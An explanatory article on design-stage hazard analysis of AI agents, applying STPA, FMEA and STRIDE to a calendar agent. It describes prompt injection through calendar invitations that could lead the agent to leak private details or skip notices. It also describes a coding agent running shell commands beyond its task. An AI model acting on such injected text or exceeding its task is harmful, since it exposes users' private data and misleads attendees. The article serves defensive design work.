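# Hazard analysis of autonomous AI agents at the design stage

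## What is design-stage hazard analysis of an agent?

Design-stage hazard analysis is the practice of working out how a system could cause harm while it is still only a design. Engineers developed it for fields such as aviation and chemical processing, and security specialists have a similar practice for software. For an AI agent, the design describes the agent's purpose, the tools it will have, the data and accounts those tools can reach, and the people who will use or depend on it. An analyst uses this description to list the ways the agent could harm somebody, then the requirements that would prevent them. The analyst can do this before anyone has trained the language model that will run the agent, or before the team has decided whose model to use.

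In their position paper *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that a systematic search would find in advance many of the failures that developers often describe as unintended consequences nobody could have foreseen. In their view, "unintended" only means that nobody did foresee them. Their worked example is an app that recommends hiking trails. An agent that can delete files or send payments is a harder case, because the model chooses its own steps and nobody has written down what it should do in each situation.

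### A calendar agent with three tools

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, define an agent as a program whose language model chooses which tools to call and then acts on what they return. A tool is software the agent may operate, and a tool call is one action taken through it, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The agent works in a loop in which the model decides whether to call a tool, receives the result as input, and decides again. A tool chain is a sequence of calls in which the result of one can affect the next.

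Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a small agent that serves well as a running example. Its job is to resolve scheduling conflicts whenever its user edits a calendar, and to notify the people affected. It has three tools:

- `list_events` lists all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

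A user enters an appointment for tomorrow from 12 to 1 pm to treat a sexually transmitted disease. The agent finds that it conflicts with an hour-long work meeting with Bob at noon and asks whether to move the meeting to 3 pm. The user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the medical appointment, even though no attacker was involved and the user asked for nothing improper.

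Doshi and colleagues invented this case to explain their method, so it is only limited evidence. It shows a kind of failure that an analysis could list, but not whether analysts on real projects list such failures beforehand or whether listing them prevents harm.

### Loss, hazard, threat, incident

The safety vocabulary comes from Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). A loss is any outcome that is unacceptable to the system's stakeholders, such as death, injury or a leak of sensitive information. Exposure of a private appointment is a loss for the calendar agent's user, and hearing too late that the meeting has moved may be a loss for the other attendees.

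A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Engineers cannot control the wind or, usually, the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because flying is the purpose of the aircraft. Likewise, "the agent can send email" is not a hazard for the calendar agent. "An outgoing email contains details that should be kept private from its recipient" is a hazard, even if Bob deletes the message unread.

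The literature on agents uses the word "hazard" inconsistently. Wang and colleagues use it for the part of the environment blamed in an incident report, such as a test suite that shares a database with a live website. Leveson and Thomas would call that a cause of a hazard.

"Threat" is a security term. In *What is threat modeling?*, the text of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, fifteen practitioners define threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns, and they call the output threats. In everyday use, a threat is usually a way somebody could abuse the system.

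Wang and colleagues count an event as an agent incident if an agent acted through a tool and the action either caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. Their definition includes demonstrations on products already on sale. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) separate "realized harm", where a real party suffered a consequence, from "demonstrated capability", where someone showed that an exploit was feasible. Of their 487 records, 184 involve realized harm. Anyone comparing predictions with events needs this distinction, because a researcher's demonstration results from someone deliberately looking for a failure.

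Accidents, which nobody intends, also need to be distinguished from attacks, in which somebody tries to bring about the bad outcome. The typical attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in data that the agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents they studied that did real-world harm. Kumar and colleagues classify only 92 of their 487 records as safety failures without an adversary, but their catalogue also includes 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, nearly all of which caused no actual harm. Neither figure measures how often agents fail, because both cover only what people chose to publish.

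The calendar disclosure is an accident. An attacker could cause much the same email by sending the user an invitation with instructions hidden in its description. The hazard would be the same in both cases, but a filter for injected instructions could help only against the attack.

### What a team can know before it has a model

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors for organisations to consider when deciding whether to use an agent for a given job. They include the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, whether its actions are reversible, how much freedom it has to set its own steps, and how complex the task is. A team can assess most of these from the design. The calendar agent, for example, reads every event, including private ones, and can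 write to the calendar and send messages to any address. It can easily reverse a wrongly moved meeting, but not an email to an outsider. IMDA uses almost exactly this pair of examples to illustrate reversibility.

The automation firm Dayos did this before its IT support agent went live, according to one of IMDA's case studies. It scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves password resets on its own once the user confirms. It never handles production deployments or security changes, which fall in the top tier, about a tenth of all tickets. The first two scores depend on the task, so they would be the same for any model. The case study gives no figure for the harm avoided.

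The design does not show how the model will behave. An analyst cannot tell from a list of three tools whether the model will mention the medical appointment, how often it will do so, or whether an instruction to be discreet would stop it. IMDA accepts that organisations cannot anticipate all risks upfront and recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring. Hong and colleagues treat the model as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or get facts wrong. The analyst can then ask what would happen if the model made a mistake, and what else in the system would catch it, without having to predict whether the mistake will occur.

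A limitation of such an analysis is that it lists hazards without estimating their probabilities. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI company might lose control of coding agents that it uses internally. They considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because there was no agreed way to break the scenarios into steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of what models are inclined to do.

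"Before the model exists" covers two different situations. In one, a developer is planning to train a new model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) places most risk management in this planning phase, before the final training run, on the grounds that robust containment takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as the release date approaches. The developer can partly base its forecasts on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size or computing budget and its performance, but it still has to test the model to check them. It can change the model itself, but it knows much less about the tools that customers will connect to the model.

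In the other situation, a team is building a product but has not yet chosen a model. The team knows its tools, data and users in detail, and it can read test results for the available models, but it cannot retrain them, and nobody has tested them inside this particular product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that many leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on model capabilities, which can hide the effects of configuration, access and integration with other software. The product team decides those things, which is a reason to take its situation seriously. Doshi and colleagues add that the team should keep its agent narrow, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that is supposed to do anything.

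### How it differs from testing a model

A model evaluation gives a model tasks and measures what it does, and red teaming is the adversarial version, in which testers try to make the model or the product misbehave. Both require an existing model, and only such tests can show what a given model does and how often. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, separates these tests from work that needs no model. One measure covers model-independent information such as past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews, and the next covers evaluations, including red teaming. Companies are to use the model-independent information when designing the evaluations, so hazards missed on paper can be missed in the tests too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) criticises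 red teaming for covering only the attackers that somebody imagined at design time. Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of a model show little about the organisation around it, such as whether monitoring reports arrive soon enough for anyone to act on them, and they recommend using both tests and analysis on paper.

### Two traditions

Safety engineers have several methods for finding hazards. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each component, asks how it could fail, and follows the effects through the system. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines a process part by part to find what would happen if each part deviated from its intended operation. In STPA, a newer method, the analyst models who controls what, including people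 and organisations as controllers, and looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback.

Security engineers organise their work around four questions that Adam Shostack first set out in a book on threat modeling, according to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*. They ask what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the work was good enough. To answer the first question, the analyst identifies users, active components, data and trust boundaries, according to course material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Data that crosses a trust boundary must be checked before anything relies on it. To answer the second, many analysts use STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, or attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps.

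The division between the traditions is partly habit. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA works for security and privacy as well as safety, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries. Still, an analyst who starts by asking who would attack the calendar agent may never consider the medical appointment.

### When every part works as specified

Fault trees and FMEA suited electromechanical equipment, in which accidents mostly began with something breaking. Leveson and Thomas argue that this approach assumes that components act independently, that each behaves the same alone as in the whole system, and that there are no feedback loops among them. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which was meant to shut down its descent engines when it touched the ground. Sensors in its landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected,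 but the software requirements did not mention it. No part had failed, but the software took the signals for a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up.

An agent violates the assumption about feedback by design, because every tool result returns to the model and influences the next call. Suppose an analyst applies FMEA to the calendar agent's tools. `list_events` might return nothing or an outdated calendar, `update_event` might change the wrong event, and `send_email` might fail to deliver or use the wrong address. The disclosure happened without any of these failures, since the list of events was accurate, the meeting moved to the agreed time, and the email reached the people who needed to hear about it. The harm came from private text that entered the model through one working tool and left through another.

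A model can be analysed as a component, and Hong and colleagues cite several studies that applied FMEA to machine-learning systems. But the calendar agent's disclosure doesn't count as a component failure, because a failure is a departure from a specification and nobody had specified what a notification must leave out. Doshi and colleagues identify that requirement only through their analysis, after asking what the user values and how the agent could damage it.

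Carlucci and colleagues set the older methods aside for similar reasons, though not all of them apply to the calendar agent. They objected that fault trees need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. That is not a problem here, because a single indiscreet email has one. They also objected that FMEA examines parts one at a time and misses problems that arise from their interaction, which is fully true for the calendar agent. A fault tree could represent the disclosure well enough if someone had already thought of it and made it the top event. FMEA starts from the parts, so it would give the analyst little reason to think of the disclosure.

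## How does STPA work on an agent, step by step?

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen. In STAMP, harm occurs when the controls on a system fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. Leveson and Thomas describe this as treating safety as a control problem instead of a failure-prevention problem. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank until the metal weakens and the tank bursts. STAMP covers these chains and also accidents in which no part failed, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

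The basic unit in STAMP is a loop in which a controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller keeps a picture of the process's current state, called the process model, and uses a decision rule to choose the next command. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was so soft that, with the crosswind, the switches on the wheels did not register it, and the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual, so they raised engine power, which would have slowed the aircraft if the reversers had been open. Instead, the aircraft sped up and eventually hit a highway embankment.

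Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include interlocks, procedures, training, regulation and insurance. The calendar agent's control system therefore includes the user who approves a change and an employer's privacy policy.

STPA applies this model in four steps. The analyst lists losses and hazards, diagrams who controls what, identifies how each command could be unsafe, and works out why that might happen. Doshi and colleagues take their calendar agent through the first step and then go straight to requirements. The control structure, table and scenarios below extend this example using the handbook's rules, as an illustration of the method rather than a published result.

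### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

Doshi and colleagues start by identifying the agent's stakeholders. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at a meeting are indirect ones. The analyst lists what each stakeholder values and restates each value as a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Attendees value timely communication, so late notice of a change is another. Doshi and colleagues also mention that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or overwrite an important event, so a calendar the user can no longer rely on is a third loss.

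The analyst then looks for states of the system that could lead to these losses, and inverts each one into a constraint. Four hazards are enough here:

| Hazard | State of the system | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An outgoing email contains details that should be kept private from its recipient | No outgoing email may contain such details |
| Wrong entry | An event has a time or details that the user did not agree to | Events must match what the user agreed to |
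| Stale notice | The latest notice to an attendee does not match the calendar | Each attendee's latest notice must match the calendar |
| Open clash | Two of the user's events still overlap when the first one begins | The overlap must be gone before the first event begins |

Under the handbook's rules for this step, a hazard should describe the whole system, not one part of it. "`send_email` leaks data" would break this rule and direct the rest of the search towards the mail tool. A constraint also should not name a solution. If the analyst wrote "filter outgoing email" at this point, the team might never consider keeping the private details away from the agent.

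Constraints can also state what must happen if prevention fails. Carlucci and colleagues write three constraints for each hazard: one to prevent it, one to detect it and return to a safe state, and one to recover after a loss. The last two are easy to write for a wrong entry, which the agent can undo. For a disclosure, safety depends almost entirely on prevention, because nobody can undo a sent email.

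### Step two: who controls what

A control structure shows each controller, the commands it can give and the feedback it receives. For the calendar agent it has these links:

- The user controls the agent. The commands are an edit to the calendar, which starts the agent, and a yes or no to a proposed change. The feedback is the agent's question and anything it reports afterwards.
- The user also controls the calendar directly by adding and editing events, and sees the result on the screen.
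- The agent controls the calendar through `update_event`. The feedback is the list that `list_events` returns, along with any result from `update_event` itself.
- The agent controls the mail service through `send_email`. The feedback is, at most, a sign that the service accepted the message.
- Attendees receive the agent's emails. They can also send invitations, whose text then appears in the calendar. They have no way to reply to the agent.

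Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw, and here it exposes two. The first is that none of the agent's three tools can read email. Doshi and colleagues suggest that such an agent might negotiate over email, but this one would never find out if Bob replied that 3 pm doesn't suit him. The second is that the user approves the new time but has no feedback path that shows the text of the email before it is sent.

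It is not always obvious who controls whom. The handbook links control to purpose and authority rather than obedience, since a pilot may disregard an air traffic controller and still be under that controller's authority. The calendar agent has no authority over Bob, so its email to him is information, not a command. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that such roles depend on context, because an AI assistant that supports people's decisions effectively becomes a controller once their organisation requires them to follow its output. If Bob's employer told staff to accept whatever time the agent set, the analyst would have to draw the email as a command.

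Classifying `list_events` as a command is also debatable, because it changes nothing in the calendar and an analyst could treat it as part of the feedback path. According to the handbook, such mistakes usually make little difference to the results, because a problem that the analyst doesn't catch as a missing command will reappear in step four as missing feedback. Treating the call as a command has the advantage of giving every tool its own row in the table.

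### Step three: how each command could be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for the wrong length of time. The last applies only to commands with a duration, such as pressing a brake.

Each entry must state the context that makes the command unsafe. Sending email is part of the calendar agent's job and is unsafe only with certain contents, recipients or timing. In the table below, the name in brackets is the hazard that could follow.

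| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent calls `list_events` | The user has added an event that overlaps another, and the agent does not read the calendar (open clash) | The agent reads full event details just before writing to someone who should not see them (disclosure) | The agent reads the calendar before the user's latest edit and acts on the old list (wrong entry) | Empty: one call returns one list |
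| Agent calls `update_event` | The user has agreed to a move, and the agent does not make it (open clash) | The agent changes an event without the user's agreement, or sets a different time from the agreed one (wrong entry) | The agent moves an event before the user has answered (wrong entry) or after the clash has begun (open clash) | Empty: one call makes one change |
| Agent calls `send_email` | The agent has moved an event and does not notify one of the attendees (stale notice) | The email contains details that should be kept private from its recipient (disclosure) | The agent announces a move before the calendar has accepted it, and the update then fails (stale notice) | Empty: one call sends one message |
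| User confirms a change | The agent has proposed a workable move, and the user does not answer in time (open clash) | The user agrees to a move when the email announcing it will contain private details (disclosure) | The user agrees after another event has taken the proposed slot (open clash) | A standing permission to move events outlasts the occasion the user meant it for (wrong entry) |

Nine of the twelve cells for tool calls have entries. The other three are empty because each call happens once and has no duration. The analysis still covers an agent that stops too early. If it has to email ten attendees one by one and stops after six, the analyst can record the missing emails under "not given". The handbook shows the same with an aircraft's automatic brakes, where the analysis covers the same problems whether braking is one continuous command or separate commands to start and stop.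 But whether a cell is empty depends on the design. If `list_events` returned a long calendar in pages, the agent could stop after the first page and miss a conflict, so the cell would need an entry. The user's confirmation has an entry in the last column only if the product offers standing permissions, not if the user just gives a single "yes".

An analyst should therefore write down why a cell is empty, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the case is impossible or nobody considered it. In their table for a coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues left the duration column blank for all seven commands and the timing column blank for two. One of those two is running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. That blank is hard to justify, because an agent that deletes a folder before backing it up has given its commands in the wrong order. Carlucci and colleagues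 do say that they cover only a subset of what a full application would produce.

The entry for giving `list_events` is the most debatable in the table, because reading a calendar harms nobody. It is included because once the agent has read the private text, that text is part of the model's input when the model writes to Bob. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that would forbid `send_email` after `list_events`, which rests on the same reasoning. Another analyst might leave the cell empty and record the disclosure only under `send_email`. The problem would be recorded either way, but the entry under `list_events` also suggests a remedy, which is a tool that returns times without titles.

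Two of the handbook's rules matter particularly for agents. First, the context must describe the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. "The agent emails Bob because it mistakes the appointment for a work matter" breaks this rule by mixing the unsafe command with one of its causes, which belongs in step four. Second, an entry must stay in the table even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case. The disclosure entry would therefore stay even if a second model checked outgoing emails. Doshi and colleagues point out that such a check could fail to infer from an appointment's title that the appointment is sensitive.

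### Step four: why it might happen

In the last step, the analyst explains what could cause an unsafe command and how a hazard could arise even when the controller gives the right command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, divides the search by location in the control loop. The controller may choose badly despite correct information, or its information may be wrong or missing. A command may go wrong on its way to the process, or the process may not respond to it properly. For each location, Thomas gives a template that specifies the input and output, and the analyst asks what could explain the difference. He reports that in every project he lists, from nuclear power to software, this procedure found scenarios that people had previously overlooked, although he is judging his own method.

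#### What "process model" means for a language model

An automatic brake controller's process model consists of a few stored values, such as whether the aircraft has landed, and engineers can read the rules that update them. A human controller has a mental model. The handbook calls the contents of both "beliefs", so we can use the word for a language model without taking a position on whether it has a mind.

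*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the process from pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning. The calendar agent needs more than this. Training gives the model general expectations, such as what people put in a rescheduling email or which subjects are sensitive, but not the time of Bob's meeting or what the user agreed to. Those facts are in the text the model receives during the session (its instructions, the conversation and the tool results). Some may also be in ordinary software around the model, such as a stored list of the attendees it has already notified. At the design stage, an analyst can specify what the session text and stored records will contain, but can only guess at what the model has learned from training.

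Language models also differ from brake controllers in how feedback can affect them. Thomas's generic controller separates feedback, beliefs, responsibilities and decision rules, so a false wheel-speed signal can give a brake controller the wrong speed but cannot change its rule for when to brake. In many agents, according to Doshi and colleagues, tool output joins the rest of the model's input and can influence all of its later reasoning. The description of a calendar event can then supply a false fact or, in a prompt injection, a new instruction. An analyst therefore has to treat the agent's feedback path as one that can also carry commands.

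#### Two unsafe commands worked through

In the first case, the disclosure, the agent emails Bob about their meeting and includes the title of the medical appointment, which Bob is not invited to.

A flawed decision rule could explain it. The agent's instructions might tell it to give the people affected the reason for every change, with no exception for private reasons. Following that rule, the agent would disclose the appointment because it is the reason for the change.

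A wrong belief could have the same effect. For example, the event list correctly shows an appointment with no other attendees, but the model treats the appointment's title as ordinary office information, or treats Bob as entitled to know about the appointment because he is a party to the conflict.

Missing feedback is a third explanation. `list_events` returns titles and times but may not mark which details are private. The model then has to infer privacy from the wording, and an entry like "Dr Lee, 12 pm" may contain no clue that it is private, unlike "STD treatment".

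The disclosure could also happen even if the agent gave a harmless command. The agent might send Bob a single sentence with the new time, and the mail tool might attach the user's whole schedule for the day. Or the address might belong to a mailing list with more people on it than anyone remembers. Instructions to the model would not prevent either problem.

The second unsafe command is an omission: the agent moves the noon meeting and never emails Bob.

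Here the wrong belief might be that Bob already knows. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume an earlier command succeeded, especially when no feedback could show that it failed. The agent might have tried to email Bob, received no error, and recorded him as notified.

Missing feedback could combine with this kind of assumption. Suppose `update_event` moves the meeting but times out before it returns a result. The agent concludes that the move failed, tells the user so, and sees no reason to write to anybody. Bob arrives at noon for a meeting that the calendar shows at 3 pm. An analyst who wrote only "tool times out" would miss how the timeout and the assumption together produce the stale notice. The handbook calls listing single factors the most common mistake in step four and says it amounts to doing an FMEA.

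The decision rule may be at fault if the instructions say to notify "people affected" and the model emails only the organiser of the meeting. The agent may also send the right email at the right moment, but a spam filter may hold it back or Bob may be on a train without a connection. The hazard is the same in these two cases, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

To cover security as well as safety, the handbook adds one question at each point in the loop, which is whether an adversary could cause the problem. For both commands, an adversary could do so with an invitation that contains hidden instructions. For example, the adversary could cause the omission by writing in the invitation's description that all attendees already know. The analyst can use the same control structure for these attacks, but needs somebody who knows enough about them to answer the question.

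The user's confirmation should be analyzed the same way, because the user is also a controller with a process model. When the agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 pm, the user may think the question is only about the time and assume that the agent will be discreet. Saying "yes" is sensible given what the question shows. Barrett and colleagues include this kind of mistaken assumption, in which a human controller overestimates an AI system's ability, among their causes of lost control.

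### The requirements that result

To obtain requirements, the analyst inverts the unsafe commands in the table and adds whatever would prevent the scenarios. The first two below come from Doshi and colleagues, and the rest follow from the extended example:

1. Emails about an event include only its essential details (time, location, title and description). They contain no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
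2. After updating an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees.
3. The agent changes an event only after the user has agreed to that change, and rereads the calendar immediately beforehand.
4. The agent announces a change only after the calendar has confirmed it.
5. `list_events` shows who is invited to each event and which details are private.
6. The confirmation question shows the user the email that will go out.
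7. Failed deliveries and attendees' replies reach either the agent or the user.
8. Any standing permission ends with the task for which the user gave it.

Some of these still need work. The first allows an event's title and description, but the user may have typed private notes about Bob into the description of their meeting. The second uses the word "promptly", which nobody can test until someone sets a time limit. The handbook's examples mark such gaps "TBD". The model may not follow these sentences if the team only puts them in its instructions, so turning them into rules that software can enforce is a separate task.

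For the table's thirteen filled cells, the analyst needed to know what each tool returns or changes, what the user has to approve, and who may see which details, but nothing about the model. This is because, under the handbook's rule about context, every entry describes the real calendar, email or agreement rather than the model's interpretation of it. The table would therefore stay the same if the team switched to another model.

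Step four depends more on the model. The team can work out the scenarios about timeouts, missing privacy labels, mailing lists and spam filters from the design alone. An analyst who treats the model as unreliable, as Hong and colleagues do, can also list the scenario in which the model misjudges a title, but how often that happens depends on the model.

### Where the analyst's judgement enters

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that another team given the same documents might well draw a different control structure and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which cannot eliminate such judgements but are meant to make them open to inspection.

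Analysts have to judge where to draw the system's boundary. The handbook advises including the parts over which the designers have some control. For the calendar agent, that includes its instructions and tools but not Bob's spam filter. The user's employer is harder to place, because a team selling the agent to other companies cannot write those companies' privacy policies, while a team building it for its own company perhaps can. Hong and colleagues deliberately look beyond the usual boundary for the hazards of their hiking app, which leads them to consider trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

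The number of items an STPA analysis produces mostly reflects how finely the analysts divided the material, so it is poor evidence of how thorough the analysis was. With help from a language model, Hong and colleagues identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for the hiking app, then merged the hazards into 50. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping system-level hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 loss scenarios, found them far too granular, and grouped them into about 30.

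The level of detail also determines which commands appear in the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help with safety analysis.

The control structure in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) has five controllers: the language model, a layer that validates its output, a component that runs votes, a gate that controls exports, and an on-call engineer. The hazards the paper reports include a model call that nobody logs and a report that is emailed while validation errors remain unresolved. An analyst who drew the whole tool as a single box would have had no export command to examine. The calendar agent above is drawn as a single box. Splitting it into the model and the program that executes the model's calls would add a row for the program, which might execute a call that the user had just refused.

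The third judgement is which contexts to consider. Five yes-or-no facts about a call to `send_email` give 2⁵ = 32 contexts: whether the recipient is invited to the event, whether the recipient works for the same company, whether the email mentions any other event, whether the user agreed to the change, and whether the calendar accepted it. Three of the ways a command can be unsafe apply here, so there are 96 cases, and the table has three cells for them. Most of the 96 are harmless or repeat one another, but the analyst decides which ones to write down. The 32 contexts also leave out any fact that nobody thought of, such as that an assistant reads all of Bob's email.

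### Why a full table does not prove completeness

Leveson and Thomas call their four categories, which form the columns of the table, "provably complete". This is a reasonable claim, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The proof does not cover the rest of the table, where the rows come from the control structure, the contexts from the analyst, and the hazards from the list of stakeholders in step one.

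An omission in step one can therefore go unnoticed through every later step. The calendar agent's stakeholders so far are the user and the attendees, but events also mention other people, such as a colleague whose medical leave the user has to plan around. The first requirement lets the user authorise the release of private information, including the colleague's. The colleague's diagnosis could therefore reach the whole department even if every cell is filled in and every requirement is met.

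A row can also be too broad to be useful. The calendar agent's three tools each do one narrow thing, but a coding agent with shell access can do almost anything on the computer through a single command. For the case where the agent gives that command, Carlucci and colleagues write that the agent executes shell commands beyond the scope of its task. This entry is correct and fills the cell, but it covers everything from checking the weather to deleting a production database.

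Thomas says his templates make results depend less on who does the analysis, and that their formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of properties such as scenario coverage. Any such proof would start from the control structure someone drew. Barrett and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

A further difficulty for agents is that the table covers one command at a time, while the calendar disclosure needed two, a read followed by an email. The sequence appears in the table only because the context for `list_events` includes an email the agent is about to write. An analyst who didn't already know about the medical appointment might well have left that cell empty.

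## How do data-flow threat modelling and attack trees examine the same agent?

Data-flow threat modelling starts with a diagram of how information moves through a system, while an attack tree starts with something an attacker wants. Analysts can apply both methods to the same description of the calendar agent used for STPA, but they will find partly different problems with each. The diagram, threats and tree below again extend the example from Doshi and colleagues.

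### The calendar agent as a data-flow diagram

*Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) describes the version of the method that Microsoft used. A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (such as files and databases), data flows (one-way arrows) and interactors (people or services outside the system). For security work, the analyst adds trust boundaries.

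The calendar agent has two outside parties: the user, and everyone else who can send an invitation or receive an email, from Bob to a complete stranger. It has three processes (the calendar app, the agent and the mail service) and one data store, the calendar. Eleven arrows connect them:

- The user sends edits to the calendar app, and the app displays the calendar to the user.
- Other people send invitations to the calendar app.
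- The calendar app writes events to the calendar and reads them back.
- The calendar app passes event details to the agent through `list_events`, and the agent returns changes through `update_event`.
- The agent sends the user a question, and the user sends an answer.
- The agent hands emails to the mail service through `send_email`, and the mail service delivers them to other people.

Hernan and colleagues give rules for checking such a drawing. One is that data can't move straight from a person's head to a disk, an error they call psychokinesis, so a process must read or write it. A first sketch of this agent might well have an arrow from the user directly to the calendar. To correct it, the analyst adds the calendar app, and may then notice that the app also accepts text from strangers.

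Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a line between areas of a system with different levels of trust. The obvious boundary surrounds the three processes and the calendar, leaving the user and other people outside. Six of the eleven arrows cross it: the edits, the display, the question, the answer, the invitations and the delivered emails. The user deserves more trust than a stranger, so a careful analyst would draw a separate boundary for each.

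### STRIDE, element by element

In STRIDE, spoofing is pretending to be somebody else, and tampering is changing data without permission. Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. Information disclosure is exposing data to people who should not have it. Denial of service is making the system unavailable, and elevation of privilege is gaining powers one was never given.

In Hernan and colleagues' chart, all six threats apply to a process, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a flow or a store, and only spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside party. The diagram has 3 processes, 11 flows, 1 store and 2 outside parties, so it produces 3 × 6 + 11 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 58 questions. The table lists some of the answers.

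| Element | Threats an analyst might list |
|---|---|
| The user | Spoofing: a thief signs in with the user's password. Repudiation: the user denies having agreed to a move, and no record proves otherwise |
| Other people | Spoofing: a stranger sends an invitation in Bob's name. Repudiation: an attendee denies having sent an invitation |
| The calendar (store) | Tampering: someone changes the time of an event. Information disclosure: someone without permission reads private entries. Denial of service: junk invitations fill the calendar |
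| Emails on their way to other people (flow) | Tampering: someone changes the new time. Information disclosure: someone reads the message in transit. Denial of service: someone blocks the notice |
| The agent (process) | Spoofing: another program poses as the agent and asks the user to approve a change. Tampering: text in an invitation alters what the agent does. Repudiation: no log shows why the agent sent an email. Information disclosure: the agent reveals event details to an outsider. Denial of service: a flood of invitations uses up the agent's budget for model calls. Elevation of privilege: a stranger who may only send invitations gets the agent to use `send_email` |

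The STPA table omits some of these, including the stolen password and the missing log. An STPA analyst could find both in step four by asking about adversaries and feedback, but STRIDE covers them directly. However, STRIDE has no category that naturally fits an agent that moves a meeting and never tells Bob. Denial of service comes closest, but it suggests that somebody blocked a message, and the agent never sent one.

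### How an invitation gets past the boundary

Suppose a stranger sends a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction to the agent. The text crosses the trust boundary once, when it enters the calendar app. The app can check that the date is valid and the description is not too long, which is all it needs to display the event safely. It stores the event, and `list_events` later passes the text to the agent through a data flow that lies entirely inside the boundary.

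An analyst might never examine that arrow. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, defines eight trust zones and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. Hernan and colleagues accept that an internal flow deserves less effort than an exposed one, but advise the analyst to examine it anyway, because the trust boundary may be in the wrong place.

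For an agent, the obvious correction is to add a second trust boundary where software assembles the model's input. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) draws one there and another where the agent's software turns the model's output into tool calls. A post on Microsoft's security blog likewise calls the assembly of prompts a "first-class security boundary". The added boundary makes the threat visible on the diagram, but it is useful only if something can check what crosses it, and deciding how to do that is difficult.

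In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that came from the developer, the user or a stranger.

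For the calendar agent, a single model input may contain the developer's instructions, the user's "yes" and the stranger's invitation. If the model then requests to send an email, the request doesn't reliably show which text led to it. The analyst can draw a trust boundary between the stranger and the agent but cannot extend it through the model, so the diagram doesn't show whether the model's output can be trusted.

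David C assumes the worst case, in which a successful injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the tools could do. This assumption is convenient at the design stage because it requires no estimate of how easily an injection would succeed. An attacker with access to the calendar agent's three tools could read every event, move any meeting and write to anybody in the user's name.

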